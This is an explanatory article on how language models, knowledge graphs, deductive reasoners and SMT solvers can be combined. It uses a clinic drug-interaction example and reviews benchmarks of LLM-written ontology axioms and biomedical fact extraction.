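# Combining language models with knowledge graphs and deductive reasoners: what each part does reliably and where hallucination prevents use

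## What language models, knowledge graphs and reasoners each contribute

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that produces likely continuations of its input. A knowledge graph stores explicit facts, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. A deductive reasoner is a program that derives what follows from given facts and rules. Engineers combine these parts because their abilities hardly overlap. A language model can process a doctor's letter or a paragraph of tax law, which a reasoner cannot. A reasoner derives only what its facts and rules support, which cannot be guaranteed for a language model. Builders and users of a combined system need to know which part performs each step, because an error in one step passes into the next.

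### A graph, a rule and a derivation

Suppose a clinic stores four facts about a patient, Ana, and her drugs:

1. Ana – takes – warfarin
2. Ana – takes – ibuprofen
3. warfarin – is an – anticoagulant
4. ibuprofen – is an – anti-inflammatory painkiller

Each line is a triple. The subjects and objects can be drawn as points and the relations as labelled arrows between them, which is why the whole is called a "graph". *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its present popularity to 2012, when Google announced a product of that name. Some graphs are public, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. Companies keep others for their own use in search, commerce or finance.

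The drug database in *Exploring DrugCentral* describes warfarin as a widely used anticoagulant, a drug that keeps blood clots from forming and growing. Its danger is bleeding, and according to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, taking it with an anti-inflammatory painkiller nearly doubles the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut compared with warfarin alone. The clinic therefore adds a rule: IF a person takes a drug x, and x is an anticoagulant, and the same person takes a drug y, and y is an anti-inflammatory painkiller, THEN that person has a bleeding alert.

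The reasoner looks for replacements that make every condition of the rule match a triple. With Ana as the person, warfarin as x and ibuprofen as y, triples 1 and 3 satisfy the first two conditions and triples 2 and 4 satisfy the other two, so the reasoner adds a fifth triple, Ana – has – bleeding alert. It then goes through the rules again, because the new triple may satisfy the conditions of another rule (for example, that a pharmacist must review anyone with a bleeding alert), and it stops when a pass adds nothing new. Hogan and colleagues call this procedure materialisation. Another method leaves the graph as it is and expands the question instead, so that a search for people with a bleeding alert becomes a search for people who take both kinds of drug.

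Hospitals run rules of this type, with more conditions. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, wrote rules for eight drug combinations and ran them with a rule engine on coded patient records. Their rule for warfarin with antidepressants also depends on the patient's age, any history of stomach ulcers or bleeding, and other drugs, including anti-inflammatory painkillers. They added such conditions because clinicians dismiss up to 90% of interaction alerts, mostly as irrelevant. A reasoner could apply a rule as crude as Ana's correctly and still produce alerts of little use on a ward.

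The other four triples and the rule entail the fifth triple. Under Hogan and colleagues' definition, premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. Here, Ana has an alert in every situation where the four triples and the rule hold. A single counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, is enough to show that a conclusion does not follow.

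This notion of entailment is stricter than the everyday one. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) contrasts it with textual entailment, which depends on what people would ordinarily believe. Most readers who learn that Ana takes warfarin will infer that she has a problem with blood clots, but the graph doesn't entail this without a premise connecting the drug with the condition.

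### One false fact and one missing fact

Now suppose triple 2 is false because a clerk entered ibuprofen by mistake. Ana takes paracetamol, which is not an anti-inflammatory drug. The reasoner still makes the same replacements, matches the same conditions and adds the same alert. It attaches no lower confidence to the result, because it can't check the triple against what Ana takes.

In another version, Ana still takes ibuprofen, but triple 2 is missing because she bought the drug over the counter and nobody recorded it. The reasoner finds an anticoagulant but no painkiller, so the rule does not apply and no alert appears. The screen looks the same as it would for a patient who takes only warfarin. This is the more dangerous of the two failures, and this kind of gap is common because a clinic's prescription records do not cover what patients buy for themselves.

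The reasoner made no error in either version. Here, a reasoner is logically sound if it derives only conclusions that its premises entail, whether or not those premises are true. (Philosophers often also require true premises before calling an argument sound.) Soundness guarantees that the alert follows from the triples and the rule, but not that the triples match what is in Ana's kitchen cupboard or that the rule matches medical knowledge.

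A sound reasoner can also miss valid conclusions. Hogan and colleagues point out that no program can decide every entailment correctly and always halt when ontologies may use all the features of the standard languages. Designers must therefore accept a program that always halts but misses some entailments, restrict the features that an author may use, or accept a program that may run forever on some inputs. Hogan and colleagues suggest restricting the features in fields such as medicine, where a missed conclusion can do harm. An alert can therefore be absent because facts are missing or because the reasoning method is incomplete, and whoever chose the reasoner controls only the second cause.

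### Ontologies and the open-world assumption

The clinic's graph uses terms that somebody has to define. They have to decide whether Ana "takes" a drug that her doctor prescribed but she never collected, and whether a painkilling gel counts. An ontology settles such questions by convention. It is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms that state how they are connected. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an ontology in which an event has exactly one venue. Under that convention the Olympics are not an event, though a different and equally legitimate ontology would count them as one.

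An axiom is a statement that the ontology treats as always true. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on five common types, all of which the clinic could use. A subclass axiom states that every anticoagulant is a drug. A disjointness axiom states that nothing is both a person and a drug. A subproperty axiom makes one relation a special case of another, so that anyone who "takes daily" a drug also "takes" it. A domain axiom states that the subject of "takes" is always a person, and a range axiom states that its object is always a drug.

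The vocabulary also limits which rules anyone can write. Chou and colleagues had to drop the branch of their adrenaline and beta-blocker rule that depended on whether a dentist, dermatologist or plastic surgeon was using the adrenaline. The data format they used had no direct link between a drug and the condition it was treating, so the reasoner had nothing to match.

The Web Ontology Language, the most widely used standard for ontologies, makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the graph neither contains nor entails is unknown, not false. Ordinary databases usually make the closed-world assumption, under which such a statement counts as false. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a tourism graph that contains no flight between the Chilean cities of Arica and Viña del Mar. Asked whether such a flight exists, a closed-world system returns "no", while an open-world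 system cannot rule it out.

The choice between closed-world and open-world reasoning matters for Ana when a rule depends on an absence. Suppose the clinic adds this rule: IF a person takes an anticoagulant and takes no anti-inflammatory painkiller, THEN no special precautions are necessary. Ana's ibuprofen is missing from the record, so a closed-world reasoner concludes that she takes none and needs no precautions. An open-world reasoner derives nothing, because the record is compatible with her taking ibuprofen and with her not taking it. It would need an explicit negative fact, perhaps one that a nurse enters after asking her. Open-world reasoning avoids the false reassurance but leaves many questions open, and an office that has to grant or refuse something cannot leave them open for long. Some systems treat selected parts of the data as complete and the rest as open, but then someone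 has to judge which parts are complete.

The same standard also does not assume that two names refer to two things. If Ana's record lists both ibuprofen and the brand name Advil, a reasoner that assumes different names mean different drugs will count two painkillers where she has one. Without that assumption, the reasoner cannot count two painkillers unless it is given an axiom that the entries differ.

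### What an SMT solver adds

The rule for Ana needs only matching, but many rules about drugs, benefits or machines also contain numbers, such as doses, dates, incomes and pressures. The people who write these rules often want to know whether a rule works for every possible case, not just for one patient. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check this. It decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, given the laws of some theory such as arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) gives a small example using Z3, a widely used solver. Given whole numbers a and b with a greater than 7, b at least 10, and a + 2b equal to 28, Z3 returns a = 8 and b = 10.

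*Using SMT Solvers to Validate Models for AI Problems* (2019) lists the three answers a solver can give: "sat" if the conditions can hold together, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if its methods cannot settle the question. To prove a general claim, an engineer gives the solver its negation. If the answer is "unsat", the claim holds in every case. If the answer is "sat", the values the solver returns are a counterexample.

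Suppose a clinic wants an alert whenever a patient has warfarin and ibuprofen on the same day. A programmer writes a rule that applies if the ibuprofen course begins during the warfarin course. The engineer asks the solver for a patient who has both drugs on some day but gets no alert. One possible answer is a patient who has warfarin from day 5 to day 20 and ibuprofen from day 1 to day 10. The courses overlap from day 5, but the rule does not apply because the ibuprofen began first. The programmer changes the rule so that it applies if each course begins no later than the other ends. The solver now returns "unsat", meaning that no such patient is possible, so the clinic knows that the rule catches every overlap. No finite list of test patients could have established this. The clinic still has to check separately whether the dates recorded for Ana are right.

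A "sat" answer is easier for a person to check than an "unsat" answer, because anyone can put its dates into the rule and see the failure. An "unsat" answer contains nothing to inspect, and solvers are large programs that have bugs. *Using SMT Solvers to Validate Models for AI Problems* describes Z3 as trustworthy because it provides a witness for "sat" and a proof for "unsat". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found cases where Z3 and other solvers returned a wrong "unsat", and defects in three proof checkers.

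Philipp's remedy is to accept an "unsat" answer only with a certificate, a list of small steps that a separate, formally verified checker can follow. One of his examples has two statements, x and y, and four conditions: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. The certificate first derives x, because if x were false, the first condition would require y to be true and the second would then fail. With x true, the third condition requires y to be true and the fourth then fails, so the four conditions cannot all hold. The checker does not have to search, so it can be small. Philipp says that people must still review whether the specification expresses what they meant, because a wrong specification can pass every check.

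### Why a language model's output varies and can be false

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network processes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder then picks the next token, often by a random draw that favors more probable tokens. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

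Suppose a model reads Ana's record and a question about whether she needs an alert, then assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". If the first word is sampled directly from these probabilities, about one run in ten begins with "No", and the model then continues from that word, often giving reasons that support it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that when a program acts on the output, one different token can lead to a different search query or action.

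Operators can make a model always choose the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Outputs may still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can change the order of the additions. Calculations designed to give the same result at every batch size can remove this variation.

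A repeatable output can still be false. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

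"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would therefore also be a good judge, so if no good judge is possible, the model must generate falsehoods. Under the paper's assumptions, the rate of false outputs is at least roughly twice the rate of misjudgements. Birthdays are a hard case because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, the theory predicts false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions after the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors.

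Hallucination is avoidable despite this argument, since a program that always returned "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of the tests developers use to compare them. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Developers who optimize for such tests will tend to get models that guess, whereas an SMT solver can return "unknown" without such a penalty.

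Putting the relevant triples into the model's input helps with extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that one can check only against outside sources. Intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input itself, can still arise when the model rewrites retrieved facts into an answer, as Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose note in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews research in which models relied on whether a conclusion had appeared in their training text rather than on the premise they were given.

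In Ana's case, the model's reliance on training can help or hurt. If triple 4 were missing, the reasoner could not connect ibuprofen with the rule, but a language model would probably supply the connection from its training. If the clinic's graph contained a new anticoagulant with an unfamiliar name, the reasoner would treat it like warfarin, but the model might not. The information the model adds from outside the premises is often correct and sometimes fills a gap in the graph, but the output does not mark which parts came from the record.

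### Where a language model can enter

Much of what a reasoner needs starts as ordinary text, so a language model can take over work from people at several points. The effects of an error depend on where it occurs.

| Task for the language model | In the clinic | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing axioms | Propose that every anticoagulant is a drug | Affects every conclusion that uses the axiom, for all patients |
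| Adding facts | Read a letter and add "Ana – takes – ibuprofen" | A false alert or a missed one, usually for one patient |
| Writing queries | Turn "Who is at risk of bleeding?" into a formal search | A correct answer to a different question |
| Formalizing rules | Turn a guideline's sentence into IF and THEN | The same wrong decision for everyone in the same position |
| Checking answers | Split a chatbot's reply into claims and compare them with the graph | A false claim passes, or a true one fails |
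| Explaining results | Tell Ana why the alert appeared | A correct alert with a wrong reason, and perhaps wrong advice |
| Updating rules | Revise the rule when the guideline changes | Old and new conditions mixed in one rule |

Adding facts is called ontology population when the classes and relations already exist and the model supplies the individuals. Using a model to add facts also weakens a common argument for knowledge graphs. Dolci and colleagues recommend them as a check on language models because they hold verified, though often incomplete, facts from trustworthy sources. But *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) lists generating triples with language models among the usual methods of building a graph. A triple a model invented looks the same as one a pharmacist confirmed, unless the graph records where each came from.

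A reasoner can expose some of these errors. Suppose a model reads a letter and writes a triple backwards, as "ibuprofen – takes – Ana". The reasoner applies the domain axiom and derives that ibuprofen is a person, rather than rejecting the triple. But the graph also classes ibuprofen as an anti-inflammatory painkiller. If the ontology makes every such painkiller a drug and has a disjointness axiom that nothing is both a person and a drug, the reasoner can detect the contradiction and report it. Without the disjointness axiom, the false conclusion would be added to the other facts. If the model had instead written "Ana – takes – paracetamol" where the letter has ibuprofen, no axiom could catch the error, because the triple is well formed and consistent with the rest of the graph, so Ana would get no alert.

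## Writing the axioms of an ontology: the OntoAxiom benchmark

An axiom applies to every record in a graph, so one wrong axiom can do more damage than one wrong fact. Writing axioms is slow work for specialists, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Bakker and colleagues, whose five common axiom types appeared in the clinic example, built the OntoAxiom benchmark to measure how well models do it. They took existing ontologies, removed the axioms and asked models to supply them again.

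### The five types as formulas

Ontology engineers write axioms in description logic, the family of formal languages on which the Web Ontology Language is based. C ⊑ D means that every member of class C is also a member of class D. ¬C is the class of everything outside C, and ⊤ is the class of everything. ∃P.C is the class of things that have the relation P to at least one member of C. ∀P.C is the class of things that have P only to members of C, including things that have P to nothing.

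| Type | Formula | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | C₁ ⊑ C₂ | Every anticoagulant is a drug |
| Disjointness | C₁ ⊑ ¬C₂ | Nothing is both a person and a drug |
| Subproperty | P₁ ⊑ P₂ | Whoever takes a drug daily takes it |
| Domain | ∃P.⊤ ⊑ C | Whatever takes something is a person |
| Range | ⊤ ⊑ ∀P.C | Whatever someone takes is a drug |

The range formula looks odd because it literally means that everything in the world takes only drugs. It holds even for a chair, because a chair takes nothing. Bakker and colleagues swap the domain and range formulas but define both correctly in words. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) gives the domain formula in the form above. The swap does not affect the experiment, because the prompts contained words and examples but no formulas.

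### What the models had to do

The nine ontologies have between 15 and 93 classes each. Their subjects include railways, people, products for sale, music, pizza, smart appliances and time. Bakker and colleagues count 2,771 axioms, but this leaves out 180 subproperty axioms, which bring the total to 2,951. About 60% of the axioms are domain and range axioms.

Each model received only the names of an ontology's classes and properties (the relations), without definitions, documents or a description of the ontology's purpose. The "direct" method asked for all five axiom types in one prompt, while the "axiom-by-axiom" method used a separate prompt for each type. Prompts included zero, one or five examples, such as "Cat, Animal" for a subclass. Bakker and colleagues tested every combination of method and number of examples on twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o4-mini and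 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They ran the experiment three times and got nearly the same averages each time, so chance variation explains little of the results that follow.

OntoAxiom scores a model's answers by precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed axioms that match one in the original ontology, and recall is the share of the original axioms that the model proposed. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If an ontology has ten subclass axioms and a model proposes eight, of which four match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

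| Type | Mean F1 | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | 0.359 | 0.399 | 0.326 |
| Subproperty | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| Disjointness | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.082 |
| Domain | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Range | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.021 |

On average, only about one proposed domain axiom in 29 matched. Bakker and colleagues suggest that subclass axioms are easier because the names of a class and its superclass are often close in meaning, while domains and ranges depend on the setting. For example, a model can infer from the words alone that an anticoagulant is a drug, but whether only doctors prescribe drugs depends on the country and the clinic.

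The best model, o1, had a precision of 0.249 and a recall of 0.163, so three of every four axioms it proposed had no counterpart in the original. Its F1 was 0.197. (The paper's running text gives 0.164, but its results table and the formula both give 0.197.) Changing the prompt made little difference, as mean F1 stayed between 0.122 and 0.130 for every combination of method and number of examples.

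The highest score for a single axiom type in a single ontology was 0.642, for subclass axioms in FOAF ("Friend of a Friend"), a vocabulary for people and their online accounts. That score is an average over all models and prompts, but it is based on only ten axioms. Subclass axioms in the music ontology scored 0.218.

### Strict scoring, familiar ontologies and newer models

Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring. If an ontology has the axioms "every pizza is a food" and "every food is a thing", then "every pizza is a thing" follows from them, yet a model that proposed it was marked wrong. Models were also marked wrong for proposing true axioms that the original engineers had not written down. For example, the smart-appliance ontology has no disjointness axioms, so any that a model proposed for it counted as wrong, even if true.

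Familiarity probably worked in the other direction. FOAF is a standard teaching example, and papers about it are likely to be in the training text. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four older models the name of a concept and asked for its official code, which nobody can work out from the name. GPT-4 gave the right code for 37% of the names from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, for 13% from the Gene Ontology and for about 1% from a less widely cited ontology of anatomy. For ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, accuracy closely tracked the number of web pages containing both the name and the code.

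Recalling a code is a different task from writing an axiom, and FOAF's everyday subject could explain its high score without memorization. But a language model can't have memorized a hospital's private ontology, so the specialized railway ontology may be a better guide to the results a hospital can expect. The mean F1 over all five axiom types was 0.055 for the railway ontology and 0.221 for FOAF.

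The twelve models are also old by now, the newest dating from April 2025. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, from DeepSeek, the Qwen family and Google's open Gemma family, on a related task. The models received competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer, instead of a list of names, and had to write the whole ontology. One question for an ontology of African wildlife was "Which plants eat animals?" Answering it requires the classes Plant and Animal and the relation "eats". It also requires a class that the question does not mention, CarnivorousPlant, with axioms that every carnivorous plant is a plant and eats some animal. Li and colleagues listed the axioms needed for 118 such questions about six published ontologies, then compared the lists with 162 ontologies the models wrote.

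The models found the right classes far more often than they connected them correctly. Mean F1 was 59.7% for classes, 31.8% for properties, 15.0% for axioms of all kinds and 12.4% for domains and ranges. The generated ontology contained at least one of the axioms needed for 63% of the questions, and all of them for 2.1%. In the ontology of water systems, for example, a water meter is a meter, a meter is a sensor and a sensor is a device. The models tended to replace this chain with a single step from "sensor" to a very general class, "asset".

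These percentages aren't directly comparable with OntoAxiom's, because the models also had to choose the names. If a model gave a relation an unexpected name, the relation's domain and range weren't counted as correct either. When Li and colleagues counted only the terms that matched, F1 for domains and ranges rose to 36.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested how many correct answers strict scoring misses. They used a reasoner to derive the subclass relations that followed from each model's ontology and gave credit for these, which OntoAxiom did not do. The average share of a question's required axioms credited to the models rose only from 20.2% to 21.6%. Strict scoring therefore missed few hierarchies that were correct but written differently, though this check gives no credit for true axioms that the reference ontology lacks. Li and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the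 strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better than the results on either benchmark suggest.

Bakker and colleagues did not ask people to reconstruct axioms from bare names, so there is no human score to compare with, and two good engineers could reasonably choose different axioms. Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014), in *The usability of description logics*, tested the simpler skill of reading axioms, which anyone reviewing a model's proposals needs. Twelve computing researchers, all with at least a little training in logic, judged whether 21 conclusions followed from short sets of statements. All twelve were right on eight of the questions. Only four correctly answered a question about whether a special case of a transitive relation must itself be transitive. (It need not be. "Descendant of" is transitive, but its special case "child of" is not, because a child's child is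 a grandchild.) Only three correctly answered a question containing a statement of the form "not (A and B)", which Warren and colleagues suspect many people read as "neither A nor B".

### How one wrong domain axiom spreads

Suppose the clinic adds the relation "prescribes" to its ontology, and a model proposes Doctor as its domain: ∃prescribes.⊤ ⊑ Doctor. A busy reviewer accepts it. But the clinic also employs Ben, a nurse with the right to prescribe, and its graph contains two triples about him:

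1. Ben – is a – nurse
2. Ben – prescribes – paracetamol

As with the backwards triple about ibuprofen, the reasoner accepts the second triple and draws a conclusion from it. Ben prescribes something, and everything that prescribes something is a doctor, so Ben is a doctor. The reasoner adds this to the graph without any warning.

The new triple can satisfy the conditions of other axioms and rules. If the ontology has an axiom that every doctor may admit patients, the reasoner infers that Ben may admit patients. If a rule closes a bleeding alert once a doctor has reviewed it, an alert that only Ben has reviewed disappears from the list. The same happens with every other nurse who prescribes. Deleting the triple "Ben – is a – doctor" by hand does not help, because the reasoner derives it again on the next run.

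Suppose the ontology also has a disjointness axiom, Nurse ⊑ ¬Doctor. Ben is a nurse, so this axiom implies that he is not a doctor, but he prescribes, which implies that he is. No situation can satisfy both triples and both axioms, so together they are inconsistent. In classical logic, every conclusion then follows from them, because a counterexample would be a situation where they are all true and the conclusion is false.

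The same result can be reached step by step for any sentence, such as "Ana has no bleeding alert". Since Ben is a doctor, it is true that Ben is a doctor or Ana has no bleeding alert. But Ben is also not a doctor, so Ana has no bleeding alert. The same steps also prove "Ana has a bleeding alert".

Once the reasoner has reported the contradiction, the clinic has to repair the ontology before it can rely on any conclusion. Removing any one of the four statements makes the data consistent again, but the contradiction does not show which of them is false. If an engineer deletes the disjointness axiom, the error message disappears, but the reasoner again infers that Ben is a doctor. Adding Nurse as a second domain does not work either. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) explains that several domain axioms for one relation apply jointly,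 so everyone who prescribes would have to be both a doctor and a nurse. The clinic needs a single domain wide enough for both, such as "health professional".

So it takes a disjointness axiom to make the wrong domain visible, and the models in OntoAxiom recovered on average only 8% of those.

Ben's clinic is invented, but researchers have measured the effect of wrong subclass axioms in SNOMED CT. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, describe SNOMED CT as a clinical terminology used in more than 80 countries, increasingly in systems that support medical decisions. Specialists maintain it, so its errors show what a bad axiom does but not how often language models write one. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) took 48 subclass links that a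 physician had confirmed were wrong and calculated how each one changed searches in the records of about seven million US patients.

One of the links made "finding of thought content" a subclass of "disturbance in content of thought". A search for patients with such a disturbance returned 212,681 people, but would have returned 8 without the link. Other links had much less effect. One added about 4% to the results of a search, and 16 of the 48 involved classes with no patients in the records. Missing links also affected results. Osteoarthritis of the knee was not listed as a kind of arthritis of the knee, so a search for the broader condition found 47,552 of 660,907 patients. Researchers use searches like these to select patients for studies, not to make decisions about treatment. The results suggest that the wording of an axiom is a poor guide to the number of people it affects.

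### What experts found in ontologies written by models

Lippolis and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.1 write ontologies for a hospital, a theatre and a music scenario, with 15 competency questions for each. Two experienced engineers then marked the o1-preview and Llama ontologies as if students had submitted them. o1-preview produced the best ontologies when prompted to analyse each question, reuse established design patterns and make test cases for its own work. The engineers judged that these ontologies adequately handled 96% of the music questions and all of the theatre and hospital questions. Llama's handled between 60% and 86%, depending on the prompt and the scenario. In a separate count of the questions each ontology could handle, the models also did better than students new to the subject.

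Yet all the generated ontologies contained incorrect domains and ranges. They could still get high marks because a competency question mainly tests whether an ontology has the vocabulary for an answer. Even with the wrong domain for "prescribes", the clinic could answer "Who prescribed this drug?" correctly. The mistake would appear only when someone asked for a list of doctors.

The marks also look far better than the 2.1% of questions that Li and colleagues counted as fully covered. Much of that gap probably comes from how the answers were judged, since an expert can accept any design that works, while Li and colleagues checked for each axiom in their reference list. But the expert marking is consistent with both benchmarks on domains and ranges.

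The models also added superfluous elements, which Lippolis and colleagues defined as those not used by any of the queries for the competency questions. In o1-preview's highest-scoring ontologies, between 13% and 27% of the classes and between 29% and 55% of the relations between individuals were superfluous, as were up to 67% of the relations to plain values such as dates. In a typical case, a model wrote two relations, "employedSince" and "employmentStartDate", for the same question.

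A duplicate relation like this entails nothing false on its own. But if one clerk fills in the first relation and another fills in the second, a search that uses only one of them will miss some employees. A general class that no current question requires may still help to organize the other classes, so not every superfluous element is a fault. Lippolis and colleagues consider a moderate number of superfluous elements acceptable in a draft, since an engineer can delete them.

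### Models as suggesters of axioms

Bakker and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet write axioms unaided but can provide candidates for an engineer to accept or reject. Whether this saves any work depends on the type of axiom. Suppose an ontology needs 100 subclass axioms. At the average precision and recall in OntoAxiom, the engineer would read about 82 proposals and find 33 of the 100 axioms. For 100 domain axioms, the engineer would read about 126 proposals, find four, and still have 96 to write. Strict scoring makes both results look worse than they would be in practice, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

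Having a program suggest axioms for a person to review can work well when the task is narrow. Hao and colleagues had earlier used a program to find missing subclass links in SNOMED CT by comparing the wording of concept names and the existing links. It produced 3,228 candidates, and a physician who checked a random 100 confirmed 89. The program was not a language model, and it worked inside a large existing hierarchy. A physician could judge its proposals without knowing any logic, and the same is true of most subclass axioms a language model might propose.

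Domains and ranges need a different kind of review, because their faults are hard to see in the formula. Automatic checks help only a little. In one procedure that Li and colleagues tried, a reasoner and a scanner for common modelling mistakes checked each draft, and the model then revised it. The model produced an average of 24.2% of the axioms required per question, compared with 18.3% when it wrote the ontology in one pass. Neither the reasoner nor the scanner could have found the fault in the domain of "prescribes" without a disjointness axiom and a record of a nurse who prescribes.

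An engineer can check a proposed axiom more reliably by adding it, running the reasoner on real records, and reading the list of new class memberships. Ben's name in a list of new doctors is much easier to notice than the error in ∃prescribes.⊤ ⊑ Doctor. But if the clinic has no prescribing nurses at the time, the list will look fine, and the false conclusion will appear when the first one starts work.

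## Biomedical knowledge graphs: putting facts in and getting answers out

A finished ontology has classes, relations and axioms but no individual patients, drugs or experiments. Adding such individuals is called ontology population. In biomedicine, most of the facts are in journal articles and patents, and curators, the specialists who read these and enter the facts, cannot keep up with what laboratories publish. *Extracting chemical reactions from text using Snorkel* (Mallory, de Rochemonteix and colleagues, 2020) describes this backlog. Programs could already do part of the work then, but they often needed many hand-labelled examples, whereas a language model can start from a written instruction.

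The database accepts questions only in a formal query language, but a language model can write the query for doctors and researchers. Mistakes in populating the graph add false facts to it, but even when every fact in the graph is true, a mistake in the query can produce a false answer.

### From a sentence to a stored fact

Digital Science, a research technology company, works with the Leibniz Institute of Plant Biochemistry in Germany on BioCasNavi, a project that helps researchers choose enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The project needs a database of the substances each enzyme converts and what it converts them into. *Unlocking biochemical reactions from scientific literature and patents* (Bobach, 2026) describes the pipeline that Bobach and four colleagues built to fill this database.

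The pipeline first has to find the passages in a long patent that describe a reaction, such as "The enzyme converted ethanol to acetaldehyde in a buffer with sodium chloride." Programs label the terms using 13 ontologies, which cover chemicals, proteins, species, units of measurement and other subjects. They then replace the names with the labels, so "aspirin inhibits COX-2 in humans" becomes "CHEMICAL inhibits PROTEIN in SPECIES", and a classifier picks the relevant paragraphs. Replacing the names raised the classifier's F1 from 91% to 96%, probably because reports of reactions resemble each other more without the names of particular substances. These figures measure only how well the classifier picks passages, so the share of correct reactions in the finished database could be higher or lower.

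A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the chosen passages and fills in a fixed form, with instructions to copy names exactly and separate numbers from units. A program then looks for each name in the passage and compares it with the ontology labels. If the model wrote "acetic acid" where the patent has "acetaldehyde", the program rejects the name.

The pipeline also tests the chemistry through atom mapping, which pairs the atoms in the starting materials with the atoms in the products. Ethanol and acetaldehyde both have two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, so these pair up. If the model wrongly lists sodium chloride as a second starting material, every earlier test accepts it, because the name appears in the passage and sodium chloride is a chemical. But acetaldehyde contains neither sodium nor chlorine, so sodium chloride does not map to the product and the pipeline discards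 the reaction. A test against the schema (the classes and relations that the graph allows) cannot catch this mistake, because it checks only that there is a chemical where the schema requires one.

Most medical facts can't be checked by anything like atom mapping, because no law of nature rules out a statement such as "Ana takes paracetamol". The other steps apply to any biomedical graph.

| Step | Hallucinations it catches | Errors that remain |
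|---|---|---|
| Choose the passage | Facts a model might make up from irrelevant text | Facts in passages that the classifier misses |
| Extract into a fixed form | Output in the wrong format | Invented values in the right format |
| Search for the names in the passage | Names the model made up | Real names in the wrong roles |
| Match the names to identifiers | Names that no ontology lists | The identifier of something else with the same name |
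| Test against the schema | A disease where a drug belongs | The wrong drug |
| Test against chemistry | Starting materials that do not map to the products | Possible reactions that did not take place |
| Keep the source | None by itself, but a curator can look up the sentence | Errors in the article |
| Send doubtful cases to a curator | Misread sentences among the doubtful cases | Misread sentences that looked fine |

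A false fact of the right type passes every automatic test. Suppose the patent also contains the sentence "The mutant enzyme no longer converted ethanol to acetaldehyde." If the model misses "no longer", it records a reaction with the right names, classes and atoms, but the opposite of what the inventors observed. A curator comparing the sentence with the triple would notice the error at once, but no program would send the entry to a curator because nothing about it looks doubtful.

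Curators therefore also need to read a random sample of the accepted facts to estimate precision. Estimating recall takes more work because they also have to read some of the passages the classifier rejected.

Requiring every name to appear in the passage also lowers recall somewhat. Many articles mention an enzyme and its starting material but leave out the product, which a chemist can work out. *Interpreting biochemical text with language models* reports that GPT-4 can also infer the missing parts accurately, based on a test on articles linked to the enzyme database BRENDA. The verbatim rule would reject all of these inferred products, including the correct ones. The researchers instead measured how well the atoms mapped and how similar the molecules were, then trained a classifier on these measures to separate valid reactions from invalid ones they had constructed.

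The better policy depends on how people use the graph. A chemist looking for an enzyme to test in the laboratory wastes an experiment if an entry is false and misses a possible candidate if an entry is absent. In a graph of drug interactions, a missing entry can mean that a patient like Ana gets no alert, so a curator should review an inferred fact before anyone discards it.

### Matching names and matching ontologies

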